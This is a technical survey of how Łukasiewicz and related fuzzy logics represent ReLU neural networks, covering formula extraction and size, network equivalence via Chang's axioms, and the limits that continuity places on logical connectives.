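Łukasiewicz logic needs division to handle rational weights. Gerla (2012), in *Rational Łukasiewicz logic and DMV-algebras*, adds an operator δₙ that divides a truth value by n, for every positive whole number n. Two axioms define it. The first states that n copies of δₙx, joined by ⊕, give x. This axiom alone would let 0.7 pass as half of 1, because ⊕ caps sums at 1 and so 0.7 ⊕ 0.7 = 1. The second axiom, δₙx ⊙ (n − 1 copies of δₙx) = 0, rules this out by requiring that the copies add up to at most 1 before the cap is applied.

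The truth functions of this logic are the continuous piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients. Gerla credits the proof to Matthias Baaz and Helmut Veith. Multiplying such a function by a common denominator s of its coefficients makes them integers, and the function's values then run from 0 to s. The result can be cut into s horizontal slices of height 1, each of which has a formula in plain Łukasiewicz logic. Dividing each slice by s and adding them up gives the original function.

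The average of x and y is a simple case. Doubling it gives x + y. The slice from 0 to 1 is clip(x + y), which is x ⊕ y, and the slice from 1 to 2 is clip(x + y − 1), which is x ⊙ y. The average is therefore

δ₂(x ⊕ y) ⊕ δ₂(x ⊙ y),

or half of "x or y" plus half of "x and y". For 0.8 and 0.6 this is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

Gerla shows that deciding whether a formula is always fully true remains co-NP-complete when division is added to Łukasiewicz logic, so the problem gets no harder in the sense of complexity theory. But weights with three decimal places can require 1,000 slices for a single neuron.

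To handle real weights, *Łukasiewicz logic and Riesz spaces* (Di Nola and Leuştean, 2013) adds an operator for every real number r between 0 and 1, which multiplies a truth value by r. The identity for removing a variable still works when x is replaced by rx, or by any other term with values between 0 and 1. One can therefore remove 2.5x in three steps, as x, x and 0.5x, without slicing. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example clip(x/√2 − 2y). Removing x/√2 leaves −2y, which clips to 0, and the formula becomes (1/√2)x ⊙ ¬(y ⊕ y). For x = 1 and y = 0.2, both the neuron and the formula give about 0.31.

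With these operators, every continuous piecewise linear function from [0,1]ⁿ to [0,1] can be written as a formula. Di Nola and Leuştean also prove that adding the operators does not change which formulas without them are theorems.

Several researchers connected these logics to neural networks before Zhang and Bölcskei. In 1998 Juan Luis Castro and Enric Trillas used linear combinations of transformed Łukasiewicz formulas to describe networks with real weights and a squashing function in every layer. Linear combinations of formulas are not formulas, so this did not translate a network into the logic. Paolo Amato, Antonio Di Nola and Brunella Gerla translated networks of clipped neurons with rational weights in 2002, and Di Nola, Gerla and Ioana Leuştean extended the translation to real weights in 2013. Zhang and Bölcskei added the ordinary ReLU and the algorithm for extracting formulas.

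### Constants without new operators

Plain Łukasiewicz logic can't express the constant ½, because every formula has the value 0 or 1 when all its variables are 0 or 1.

Preto and Finger, in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, avoid this limit without extending the logic. They add a variable Z and require the formula Z ↔ ¬Z to be fully true. This happens only when both sides have equal values, so Z = 1 − Z and Z must be ½. In ordinary logic this requirement would be a contradiction. To get 1/b for any larger whole number b, they require Z to equal the negation of b − 1 copies of Z added together. A network with rational weights then becomes a pair made up of a formula φ for the output and a set of side conditions.

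This turns questions about the network into standard logical problems. One such question is whether the output can reach ¾. With Z fixed at ¼, the formula (Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z) → φ is fully true exactly when φ is at least ¾. The output can therefore reach ¾ if and only if some assignment of truth values makes this formula and all the side conditions fully true. Existing programs can solve such problems in Łukasiewicz logic. The translation is the obstacle because it first lists the linear pieces of the network's function and can take time exponential in the number of neurons. Preto and Finger hope to replace it with one that follows the network's neurons directly.

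A third option is rational Pavelka logic, which is Łukasiewicz logic with a constant for every rational number from 0 to 1. It can express x ⊕ ⅓ but not x/2, because constants shift a function without changing its slope. Gerla's logic can express both, since ⅓ is δ₃ applied to 1.

| Logic | What it adds | Slopes | Constant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | – | integers | integers |
| Rational Pavelka | rational constants | integers | rationals |
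| Rational Łukasiewicz | division by whole numbers | rationals | rationals |
| Di Nola and Leuştean's | multiplication by real numbers from 0 to 1 | reals | reals |

### Activations outside the range from 0 to 1

All these results assume that a network's inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. In *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*, Damian Heiman, Antti Kuusisto and Esko Turunen drop this assumption. They choose a number k so large that no value in the calculation falls outside the range from −k to k, and represent an activation a by the truth value

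(k + a)/(2k).

This rescaling maps −k to 0, 0 to ½ and k to 1. The formula must then reproduce the network's arithmetic on the rescaled values. In the table, p and q are the truth values for a and b, and p ⊖ q is short for p ⊙ ¬q, which equals max(0, p − q). The example uses k = 10, a = 2 and b = 1, so p = 0.6 and q = 0.55.

| Activation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −a | ¬p | −2 becomes 0.4 |
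| a + b | (p ⊖ ¼) ⊕ (q ⊖ ¼) | 3 becomes 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65 |
| ReLU(a) | (p ⊖ ½) ⊕ ½ | 2 stays at 0.6 |

The sum of two activations is encoded as p + q − ½, because p and q each include the ½ that stands for zero. The formula subtracts ¼ from each before adding them. If it subtracted ½ afterwards, 0.6 ⊕ 0.55 would first be capped at 1, and the result would be 0.5, which stands for 0 instead of 3. Multiplying by an integer weight is repeated addition, with a negation if the weight is negative.

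The formulas use the constants ¼ and ½, so they belong to Rational Pavelka logic. Heiman and colleagues prove that no formulas of plain Łukasiewicz logic can replace them. The argument about inputs of 0 and 1 is no longer enough, because the rescaled inputs may stay close to ½. The proof instead uses McNaughton's theorem, by which a formula with one variable equals, at each point, one of finitely many linear functions with integer coefficients. The constant functions never equal ½, and each of the others equals ½ at only one point, so the formula can't equal ½ throughout an interval.

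After rescaling, the plain logic cannot express even the sum of two inputs. If it had a formula for a + b, replacing q with ¬p would give a formula that computes a − a = 0 for every a. Since 0 corresponds to the truth value ½, this would be a formula for the constant ½, which the plain logic cannot express.

The main theorem in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* is that ReLU networks with rational weights and biases have the same expressive power as Rational Pavelka logic, up to rescaling. Every formula has a network that computes exactly the same values without rescaling. Conversely, for every network and every bound on its inputs, there should be a number k and a formula that reproduces the rescaled outputs.

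This second half is wrong as stated. The definitions require the same k for inputs and outputs, so the neuron ReLU(x/2) is a counterexample. For positive x, its rescaled output rises half as fast as its rescaled input, but formulas of Rational Pavelka logic have only integer slopes. The proof multiplies the whole network by a common denominator D to remove the fractions, then uses the scale kD for the output to compensate. But the formula's inputs must then be on the scale kD too, which the proof does not account for.

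The theorem can be repaired in several ways. It holds for networks with integer weights, even if the biases are fractions. It holds for all rational weights if inputs may have a larger scale than outputs. The same paper also describes a slightly stronger logic that can multiply a truth value by a constant, and the theorem holds for that logic with a single scale. The proof for the stronger logic uses a different construction, which also covers real weights if the logic has a constant for every real number.

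### Where the match ends

A formula describes a network only for a bounded range of inputs. Rescaling can make this range arbitrarily large, but one has to choose it in advance, and a larger range may need a different k and formula.

The activation functions also have to be piecewise linear. The sigmoid is curved, so none of these logics can express a sigmoid network exactly. Preto and Finger note that functions with rational coefficients can approximate any continuous function, and suggest using this for other kinds of networks, but the resulting formula would describe the approximation rather than the original network. The correspondence also excludes networks that multiply activations by each other. To cover them, Heiman and colleagues add the ordinary product as a second kind of "and".

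The last limit concerns meaning. The theorems treat a neuron's activation as a degree of truth, but they don't say what statement is true to that degree. If x and y are the brightness of two pixels, the formula for clip(2x − y) is exact, but nobody would describe an image by saying that x and not y, or x, and also x or not y. Rescaling makes this worse. One of the examples in *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* is the network

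ReLU(−8·ReLU(4x + 8y − 5) + 2·ReLU(9x + 7y + 3) + 5).

For inputs between −1 and 1, k = 112 is large enough. An input of −1 then has a truth value of 0.4955 and an input of 1 has 0.5045, so both are about half true. The general bound in the proof is much looser and gives a k of about 6 × 10²⁴.

Familiar connectives can mislead as well. The tent formula, (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), reads "x or x, but not both x and x". This is a contradiction in ordinary logic, but in Łukasiewicz logic it is fully true when x is ½. Heiman and colleagues call it debatable whether people find such logics easy to follow.

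## How large is an exact formula, and is there only one?

Zhang and Bölcskei's extraction algorithm produces an exact formula, but each of the algorithm's three steps can multiply the formula's length, so the formula can be far larger than the network.

### Where the length comes from

The first step replaces each ReLU with clipped neurons. A ReLU whose total can reach a million needs a million of them. Because a weight of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, the number of neurons can grow exponentially with the length of the network's description.

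The second step writes a formula for each clipped neuron by removing one copy of an input at a time. Each removal leaves two smaller neurons to translate, so the number of neurons can double every time. Let m be the sum of a neuron's weights, ignoring their signs, and let the length of a formula be the number of times variables occur in it. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that the formula's length is at most 2ᵐ − 1. If the neuron's lowest possible total is −i, the exact length without superfluous constants is the number of ways to choose i + 1 things out of m + 1, minus 1. For clip(2x − y), m is 3 and the lowest total is −1, so the length is 6 − 1 = 5, as in the previous section's formula. For clip(20x − 10), the length is 352,715. For neurons with one input, another procedure produces formulas whose length grows only with the square of the weight.

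The third step copies a neuron's formula into every place where the next layer uses it. Zhang and Bölcskei study this with a sawtooth function, built by applying the tent function s times in a row, which gives 2ˢ straight pieces. The tent's formula, (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), contains x four times, so each further application makes the formula four times as long. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same sawtooth, but it needs 2ˢ hidden neurons with weights of 2ˢ, and its formula grows much faster.

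| Copies of the tent | Straight pieces | Length from the deep network | Length from the shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 61 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 6,865 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | about 55 million |

No other method could avoid exponential growth here, because each occurrence of x can add at most 1 to the slope of a formula's truth function. The sawtooth has slopes of 2ˢ, so every formula for it contains x at least 2ˢ times. With s = 20 copies, a network needs only 40 hidden neurons, but any formula contains x more than a million times, and the extracted formula contains it about a trillion times.

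Deep networks can yield short formulas. Zhang and Bölcskei also generated random formulas of length 4 to 14, turned each into a deep network and ran the extraction on it. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals. Shallow networks for the same functions again gave much longer formulas.

### Naming intermediate results instead of copying them

Naming each intermediate result and reusing the name can keep a formula small. Preto and Finger (2026) use this idea in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks* to translate networks with rational weights into plain Łukasiewicz logic. As in their earlier work, the translation pairs a formula for the output with a set of side formulas that must be fully true.

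One of their examples is f(x) = x/3, which has no formula of its own in the plain logic because its slope is not an integer. The output formula is a single new variable, Z. With T as a second new variable, the side formulas are:

- T ↔ ¬(T ⊕ T), which forces T to be ⅓
- Z ⊕ Z ⊕ Z ↔ X, which makes three copies of Z add up to the input X
- Z → T, which keeps Z at or below ⅓

If X is 0.6, Z must be 0.2. Without the last side formula, Z could be anything from ⅓ to 1 when X is 1, because ⊕ cuts off sums at 1.

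Large weights need another trick, since writing 1,000 copies of a variable takes 1,000 symbols. Preto and Finger introduce one variable for the original value, one for its double, one for double that, and so on. Ten variables are enough for 1,000 copies, because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8.

The construction then handles a whole network in three steps:

1. Divide each hidden neuron's weights and bias by M, the highest total it can reach, so that its output lies between 0 and 1. Multiply the next layer's weights for that neuron by M to compensate.
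2. Write a small set of side formulas for each neuron, using the devices above.
3. Give each neuron a variable for its output, and add side formulas that make this variable equal to the matching input of the next layer.

Their example network has two hidden neurons, u = ReLU(4x/3 − y) and v = ReLU(x − y + ½), and the output clip(u + v + ½). The largest values of u and v are 4/3 and 3/2. After rescaling by these maxima, the hidden neurons compute u = clip(x − 3y/4) and v = clip(2x/3 − 2y/3 + ⅓), and the output neuron computes clip(4u/3 + 3v/2 + ½) from these new values. For x = ⅛ and y = ½, the new u is 0 and the new v is 1/12, so the output is 3/2 × 1/12 + ½ = ⅝, the same as before. Zhang and Bölcskei's first step would instead replace each hidden neuron with two clipped ones.

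Rescaling never adds neurons, and each neuron appears only once in the translation. Preto and Finger prove that the translation's running time and the size of its result are polynomial in the length of the network's description. This is consistent with the lower bound for the sawtooth, which applies only to a single formula without auxiliary variables.

### Three methods compared

Preto and Finger tested the new method, PolyTwin, against two others on random networks. The regional method, their own older one, lists the straight pieces of the network's function and the region of inputs where each applies. The compositional method follows Zhang and Bölcskei in replacing ReLUs with several clipped neurons, but it links the neurons with auxiliary variables instead of substituting formulas. This makes its formulas smaller than the original algorithm's would be.

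| Method | What it builds first | Time | Size of the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional | list of pieces and regions | slowest | smaller than compositional |
| Compositional | larger network of clipped neurons | much faster | largest |
| PolyTwin | rescaled network of the same size | fastest | smaller than compositional |

All three methods ran on 700 networks with five hidden layers and between one and seven neurons per layer. The compositional and PolyTwin methods then ran on networks with up to 20 neurons per layer, where PolyTwin's advantage became clear and the number of clipped neurons in the compositional method rose sharply. Finally, PolyTwin alone translated networks with ten hidden layers of up to 50 neurons. The largest of these, with 500 neurons, took less than five seconds on average. Larger weights did not affect PolyTwin's running time or the size of its formulas.

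Another weakness of the regional method is that its result is exact only when the pieces and regions satisfy a certain ordering condition, which 3 of the 700 networks failed. PolyTwin is exact in theory, but the program that Preto and Finger tested uses floating-point arithmetic and rounds the weights to fractions with limited numerators and denominators, so it produces an exact translation of a slightly different network. The test networks were also random rather than trained, and 500 neurons is tiny by current standards.

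### Does a copy of the network explain it?

PolyTwin's formula for the output is a single variable. The network's whole computation is in the side formulas, which give each neuron's value in terms of the values before it. These formulas add no information to the list of weights, and a neuron's variable has no more meaning than the neuron itself.

Preto and Finger suggest that a logical form may offer a new perspective on networks, but acknowledge that formulas "are not necessarily amenable to human interpretation", especially large ones. They see more promise for interpretation in the regional method, although it is slower. Its output has the form "if the inputs are in this region, the output is this weighted sum", which is closer to a rule. The number of regions could in principle be enormous, since every hidden neuron can be on or off. A network with 35 hidden neurons and one output has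 about 100 billion combinations, but most are impossible. The three networks that failed the ordering condition were this size and had only 50, 156 and 638 regions.

### Checking a network with a logic solver

Preto and Finger propose using the new translation for formal verification, which means proving that a network has a certain property for every possible input. One such property is reachability. The previous section reduced it to satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of truth values makes every formula in a set fully true.

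The second property is robustness, which they define for networks that answer "yes" when the output is at least ½ and "no" otherwise. Suppose that whenever the output is at least 0.8, changing each input by up to 0.05 should never turn the "yes" into a "no". In Preto and Finger's encoding, the premises contain two copies of the network's translation, one for the original inputs and one for the changed inputs. For each input Xᵢ there is a variable Pᵢ for the size of the change. Further premises state that

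- Pᵢ is at most 0.05,
- the changed input is either Xᵢ ⊕ Pᵢ or Xᵢ ⊙ ¬Pᵢ, which add or subtract the change without leaving the range from 0 to 1, and
- the first copy's output is at least 0.8.

The conclusion is that the second copy's output is at least ½. The network is robust exactly when the conclusion is fully true in every case where all the premises are fully true. The gap between 0.8 and ½ is necessary. If the first threshold were also ½, any network that gives both answers would fail this test, because its output is continuous and some inputs lie on the border.

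A small translation makes such questions quick to write down, but answering them may still take a long time. Satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The November experiments measured only the time taken to build the formulas. Still, the new method removes the bottleneck in the older translation.

### When two networks compute the same function

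Many different formulas can have the same truth function. C. C. Chang proved in the late 1950s that a short list of axioms accounts for all of them. If two formulas of Łukasiewicz logic have the same truth function, one can turn the first into the second in finitely many steps, each of which replaces part of the formula according to an axiom. This is Chang's completeness theorem. Most of the axioms are familiar from ordinary logic:

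- x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x, and x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z
- x ⊕ 0 = x, x ⊕ 1 = 1, and x ⊕ ¬x = 1
- ¬¬x = x, ¬0 = 1, and ¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊙ ¬y
- (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x

Most of the axioms have a counterpart with ⊕ and ⊙ swapped, and 0 and 1 swapped. Both sides of the last axiom equal the larger of x and y. Adding x ⊕ x = x to the axioms would give ordinary logic.

Zhang and Bölcskei use Chang's theorem to describe when two ReLU networks with integer weights and outputs between 0 and 1 are equivalent. Their 2026 theorem states that two non-degenerate networks of this kind compute the same function on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when their extracted formulas can be derived from each other using the axioms in Chang's theorem. In a non-degenerate network, every hidden neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, no two neurons in a layer do the same thing, and every hidden neuron has at least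 one non-zero outgoing weight.

Given the extraction algorithm, the proof is short. If two networks compute the same function, their formulas have the same truth function, so by Chang's theorem each formula can be derived from the other. Conversely, applying an axiom never changes a formula's truth function. The result also holds for rational weights with extra axioms for division, and for real weights with extra axioms for multiplication. With real weights, it also covers other bounded ranges of inputs and outputs, because the rescaling can be built into the weights.

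Researchers already knew several ways to change a ReLU network without changing its function. One can reorder the neurons in a layer, or double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. One can also split a neuron into several in the same layer. All these changes keep the number of layers the same, so they can't explain why the following two networks agree:

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) and ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1), where ρ is short for ReLU.

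Both networks compute clip(x) for every number x, but the first has two hidden layers and the second has one. For inputs between 0 and 1, the formulas extracted from them are ¬¬x and x ⊙ ¬0. Both formulas reduce to x under the axioms, since ¬¬x = x, ¬0 = 1 and x ⊙ 1 = x.

This pair is easy to follow, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The neuron ρ(x − 1) outputs 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1, so the second network is degenerate. The extra layer in the first network also has no effect on this range, because 1 − x is never negative there.

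A pair that does meet the conditions is ρ(x − y) + ρ(y) and ρ(y − x) + ρ(x), both of which compute the larger of x and y. Their formulas are y ⊕ (x ⊙ ¬y) and x ⊕ ¬(¬y ⊕ x), and the derivation takes five steps:

1. y ⊕ (x ⊙ ¬y) = (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y, by swapping the two parts
2. = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x, by the last axiom in the list
3. = (¬¬y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x, by double negation
4. = ¬(¬y ⊕ x) ⊕ x, by the rule for negating "or"
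5. = x ⊕ ¬(¬y ⊕ x), by swapping again

The second step rewrites the whole formula, which spans two layers of the network, so this step does not correspond to a change in any single neuron.

Derivations can also simplify a network. Zhang and Bölcskei give the example (x ⊙ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y)). Regrouping the part after ⊕ gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which is always 0. The formula therefore reduces to x ⊙ y, and the branch of the network that computes the second part can be removed.

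### What a flat formula loses

The last step of the extraction algorithm writes everything as one string and discards the network's layout. Zhang and Bölcskei illustrate this with two networks that both compute max(0, 6x − 5):

- ρ(ρ(4x − 3) + ρ(2x − 1) − 1)
- ρ(3ρ(2x − 1) − 2)

The first network has two neurons in its first hidden layer, which become x ⊙ x ⊙ x ⊙ x and x ⊙ x, and the next neuron joins them with ⊙. The second network has one neuron in that layer, which becomes x ⊙ x, and the next neuron joins three copies of it with ⊙. Both flat formulas are therefore six copies of x joined by ⊙, and they differ only in their brackets.

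Zhang and Bölcskei keep the layout by stopping before the last step and leaving the formulas at the nodes of a layered graph, with one node per clipped neuron. They call the result a substitution graph. For a non-degenerate network, this graph is enough to rebuild the original network exactly, including its layers and weights. They prove that three operations can turn any substitution graph into any other with the same truth function: rewriting the formula at a node with an axiom, merging a layer into the next, and splitting a layer in two.

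The intermediate graphs need not correspond to networks. In the five-step derivation above, the second step requires merging the hidden layer into the output node. That node then holds a formula for the larger of x and y, which rises with x in one region and with y in another. A single clipped neuron can't compute this, because its weights are the same in every region.

### Which formula is "the" rule?

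Several formulas can therefore represent the same network function, and even the extraction algorithm's result depends on a convention. For the neuron clip(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), Zhang and Bölcskei obtain x₁ ⊙ (x₃ ⊙ ¬x₂) in their first paper and x₁ ⊙ ¬(¬x₃ ⊕ x₂) in their second. The formulas differ only because they remove the inputs in a different order in each paper.

The standard way to settle such differences in ordinary logic is to rewrite each formula, step by step, as a list of the input combinations that make it true. Equivalent formulas produce the same list, apart from order. Łukasiewicz logic has standard forms too, but the known methods compute them from the truth function. Nobody has found a set of rewriting rules that always turns a formula into such a form. Chang's theorem guarantees that a derivation between two equivalent formulas exists, but the only general way to find one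 is to search through all possible derivations.

Testing whether two formulas are equivalent is easier than finding a derivation. φ and ψ have the same truth function exactly when φ ↔ ψ is always fully true, which a solver for Łukasiewicz logic can check. The check can be slow, but it always gives a definite answer.

Whether two formulas are equivalent also depends on which inputs are allowed. If x can only be 0 or 1, for instance, then x and x ⊕ x are the same rule. Zhang and Bölcskei extend their theorem to inputs on an evenly spaced grid, such as the numbers a computer can store with a fixed number of binary digits. Networks that differ only between grid points then count as equivalent, and additional axioms connect their formulas.

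Anyone who wants to present one formula as the rule a network follows has to choose it by a criterion of their own. The shortest formula may be the easiest to read, but it need not resemble the network's calculation. The substitution graph follows that calculation layer by layer, but two networks that produce the same output for every input can have different graphs.

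## Which logical operations can a continuous network not represent?

The output of a ReLU or sigmoid network is a continuous function of its inputs, so the network can't exactly represent an operation whose truth value jumps. Łukasiewicz logic has no such operations. In the other well-known many-valued logics, "and" is continuous, but "if" and "not" have jumps.

### How "and" determines "if" and "not"

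Most many-valued logics use a t-norm, short for triangular norm, as their "and". Havlena and Hliněná (2016), in *A Note on One Less Known Class of Generated Residual Implications*, list its four defining properties. A t-norm ∗ combines two numbers from 0 to 1 into a third, such that

- x ∗ y = y ∗ x,
- (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z),
- raising x or y never lowers x ∗ y, and
- x ∗ 1 = x.

The minimum, the product and Łukasiewicz's ⊙ are t-norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, every continuous t-norm is a combination of these three.

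The t-norm also determines an implication, called the residuum. The value of x → y is the largest z for which x ∗ z is at most y, so joining x and x → y with "and" never gives a value above y. For x = 0.8 and y = 0.4, the minimum gives an implication value of 0.4. The product gives 0.5, from 0.8z ≤ 0.4, and ⊙ gives 0.6, from 0.8 + z − 1 ≤ 0.4. If x is no larger than y, z = 1 meets the condition, so the implication is fully true in all three logics. "Not x" is defined as x → 0.

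| Logic | x and y | x → y if x > y | not x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | y | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Product | xy | y/x | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 1 − x + y | 1 − x |

### Where the jumps are

In Gödel logic, whether a formula is fully true depends only on the order of the truth values involved. The implication x → y therefore changes abruptly when x rises above y. For y = 0.3, its value drops from 1 at x = 0.3 to 0.3 at x = 0.301. A similar jump occurs wherever x = y, except at x = y = 1.

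The product implication is continuous across the line x = y, except at (0, 0), because y/x approaches 1 there. It has no limit at (0, 0), because it takes every value from 0 to 1 arbitrarily close to that point. For example, it is 0.5 when y is half of x and 0.1 when y is a tenth of x, however small both numbers are. *Introductory notes on real-enriched categories* (2024) gives this as its only discontinuity.

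Both logics have the same negation, which is discontinuous at 0. It maps 0 to 1 and every positive degree of truth to 0, so if "it is hot" is true to degree 0.001, "it is not hot" is completely false. Sigmoid units never output exactly 0, so applying this negation to their outputs always gives 0.

A continuous negation doesn't guarantee a continuous implication. For example, the t-norm that is 0 when x + y ≤ 1 and min(x, y) otherwise has the negation 1 − x, but its implication is max(1 − x, y) when x > y. The implication drops from 1 at x = y = 0.5 to about 0.5 as soon as x is slightly larger.

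### Why a continuous "if" has to be Łukasiewicz's

Menu and Pavelka (1976), in *A note on tensor products on the unit interval*, proved that if the residuum of a t-norm is continuous, the t-norm is Łukasiewicz's up to a rescaling of truth values. A rescaling is a strictly increasing function φ that maps the numbers from 0 to 1 onto themselves. The implication then has the form

x → y = φ⁻¹(min(1, 1 − φ(x) + φ(y))).

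Havlena and Hliněná fitted several functions to ratings of simple statements and of the same statements joined by "and". One of these functions is the t-norm max(0, 1 − √((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²)), which is ⊙ rescaled by φ(x) = 1 − (1 − x)². Its implication is continuous and gives about 0.43 for 0.8 → 0.4, compared with 0.6 in Łukasiewicz logic. Because the implication is curved, a ReLU network cannot represent it exactly but can approximate it as closely as desired. Panti's *Multi-valued Logics* states the uniqueness theorem without mentioning rescaling, but this example shows that the theorem holds only up to rescaling.

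A version of the theorem in *What the Łukasiewicz Axioms Mean* (2020) doesn't mention t-norms at all. It assumes only that

- the implication is continuous,
- x → y is 1 exactly when x ≤ y, and
- x → (y → z) always equals y → (x → z).

Exactly one rescaling then turns the implication into Łukasiewicz's.

Dropping the second condition allows other continuous implications, such as max(1 − x, y) and 1 − x + xy. When A is half true, they give "if A, then A" the values 0.5 and 0.75, respectively. They also allow conclusions that are too strong. For x = 0.5 and y = 0, the second implication is 0.5. Combining it with x, using the product as "and", gives 0.25, although y is completely false.

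Menu and Pavelka's proof has four steps.

1. Choose a z below 1 and let f(x) = x → z, for x between z and 1. This function falls from f(z) = 1 to f(1) = z and, being continuous, takes every value in between. By the definition of the residuum, x ≤ f(f(x)). Since f reverses order, applying it to both sides gives f(x) ≥ f(f(f(x))). Every y between z and 1 equals f(x) for some x, so y ≥ f(f(y)). Together with y ≤ f(f(y)), this means that f(f(y)) = y, so f never gives two numbers the same value.
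2. For z = 0, this means that ¬¬x = x. The definition of the residuum also gives ¬(x ∗ y) = x → ¬y, so x ∗ y = ¬(x → ¬y). The t-norm is therefore continuous too.
3. Suppose that a ∗ a = a for some a strictly between 0 and 1. By continuity, any y ≤ a equals a ∗ u for some u, so a ∗ y = a ∗ a ∗ u = a ∗ u = y. If x ≥ a, then x ∗ y lies between a ∗ y and 1 ∗ y, which are both y, so x ∗ y = y. For any b < a, it follows that x → b is b for every x from a to 1. This contradicts step 1, so there is no such a.
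4. Earlier theorems by Faucett and by Mostert and Shields show that a continuous t-norm without such an a is either the product or ⊙, up to rescaling. The product's implication is discontinuous at (0, 0), which leaves only ⊙.

Menu and Pavelka also proved that if the implication is discontinuous only at (0, 0), the t-norm is the product, up to rescaling.

### How large the error has to be

For y = 0, the Gödel and product implications are 1 at x = 0 and 0 for every larger x. Any continuous function N that approximates this has an error of at least ½ somewhere. If N(0) is ½ or less, the error at 0 is at least ½. If N(0) is more than ½, then by continuity N is also more than ½ at some points just above 0, where the correct value is 0. The error of 1/8 in approximating a discontinuous T_P arose in the same way from a jump of 1/4.

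A steeper slope doesn't lower this bound, but it makes large errors rarer. The neuron ReLU(1 − kx) is correct at 0 and from 1/k onwards. Its error is ½ or more only for x between 0 and 1/(2k), which is 0.05 for k = 10 and 0.0005 for k = 1,000. The worst error is a poor measure of quality, because a useless network that always outputs ½ achieves the lowest possible worst error. However, a steeper slope also magnifies errors in the input. With k = 1,000, an input error of 0.0005 can change the output by ½.

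The approximation can even work better than the exact operation. In an earlier example, a KBANN unit that should have been off output 0.002. Gödel negation turns this into 0, so both the statement and its negation count as false. The approximation ReLU(1 − 10x) turns it into 0.98.

The Gödel implication has smaller jumps away from y = 0. It falls from 1 to y as x rises past y, so a continuous network's error near that point is at least (1 − y)/2, or 0.2 for y = 0.6.

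A step function jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold θ, so a continuous network again has an error of at least ½. The function clip(1 + k(x − θ)) matches the step except between θ − 1/k and θ.

Some logics also have an operator △ for "completely true". The value of △x is 1 if x = 1 and 0 otherwise, so it has the same error bound. Łukasiewicz logic can approximate △x by joining k copies of x with ⊙, which gives the value max(0, 1 − k(1 − x)). With ten copies, 0.95 becomes 0.5, and anything up to 0.9 becomes 0. More copies bring the formula closer to △, but no formula equals it.

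Adding △ to Łukasiewicz logic is enough to define all of Gödel logic. Gödel negation is △(1 − x), and the Gödel implication is the larger of △(x → y) and y, where → is Łukasiewicz's implication. Networks with step units can represent these operations exactly, since △ is a step unit with threshold 1, but gradient descent can't train step units.

### Which laws fail between 0 and 1

Even continuous connectives don't obey all the laws of ordinary logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, for example, x ⊕ x equals x only when x is 0 or 1. If "or" is the maximum instead, "x or x" always equals x, but the law of excluded middle, "x or not x", fails. When x = 0.5 and "not x" is 1 − x, "x or not x" is only 0.5.

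The table shows which laws hold for all truth values. The headings give the operations for "and", "or" and "not", in that order.

| Law | min, max, 1 − x | ⊙, ⊕, 1 − x | xy, x + y − xy, 1 − x | min, max, Gödel negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or x = x | yes | no | no | yes |
| x or not x = 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| x and not x = 0 | no | yes | no | yes |
| not not x = x | yes | yes | yes | no |
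| x and (y or z) = (x and y) or (x and z) | yes | no | no | yes |

No t-norm satisfies all these laws. If x ∗ x = x for every x, the t-norm must be the minimum, because for x ≤ y we have x = x ∗ x ≤ x ∗ y ≤ x ∗ 1 = x. Similarly, the law "x or x = x" forces "or" to be the maximum. The maximum of x and "not x" is 1 only if one of them is 1, so excluded middle would require the negation of 0.5 to be 1. Negating 0.5 twice would then give 0 rather than 0.5.

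Rules that are equivalent in ordinary logic can therefore give different results in a network. For example, the rule y ← a ∧ b is redundant in ordinary logic if the rule base already contains y ← a. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, the rule y ← a alone gives y the value 0.6. In Łukasiewicz logic, the other rule contributes a ⊙ b = 0.5, and joining the two values with ⊕ raises y to 1. Simplifying such rules by the ordinary laws before encoding them may change what the network computes.

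Repeating a statement should sometimes add information. Panti describes Daniele Mundici's interpretation of Łukasiewicz logic as a guessing game in which the person answering may lie a limited number of times. In this game, hearing "the number is 7" twice is more informative than hearing it once.

### Inputs that are only 0 or 1

A continuous network can still encode ordinary rules exactly, because their inputs are always 0 or 1. On these inputs, Gödel negation equals 1 − x and △x equals x. Gödel negation jumps between 0 and the positive numbers just above it, but no inputs fall there, so a network can join the values at 0 and 1 with a straight line. All the laws in the table hold again, and later layers also receive only zeros and ones, because the connectives turn zeros and ones into zeros and ones.

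*Logical Neural Networks* (Riegel, Gray and colleagues, 2020) combines ordinary and many-valued reasoning. The network has one neuron for each connective in a set of formulas, and a neuron for "and" can compute the minimum, the product or the Łukasiewicz conjunction ⊙. Designers can constrain the network to match ordinary logic exactly whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, and it can still process values in between.

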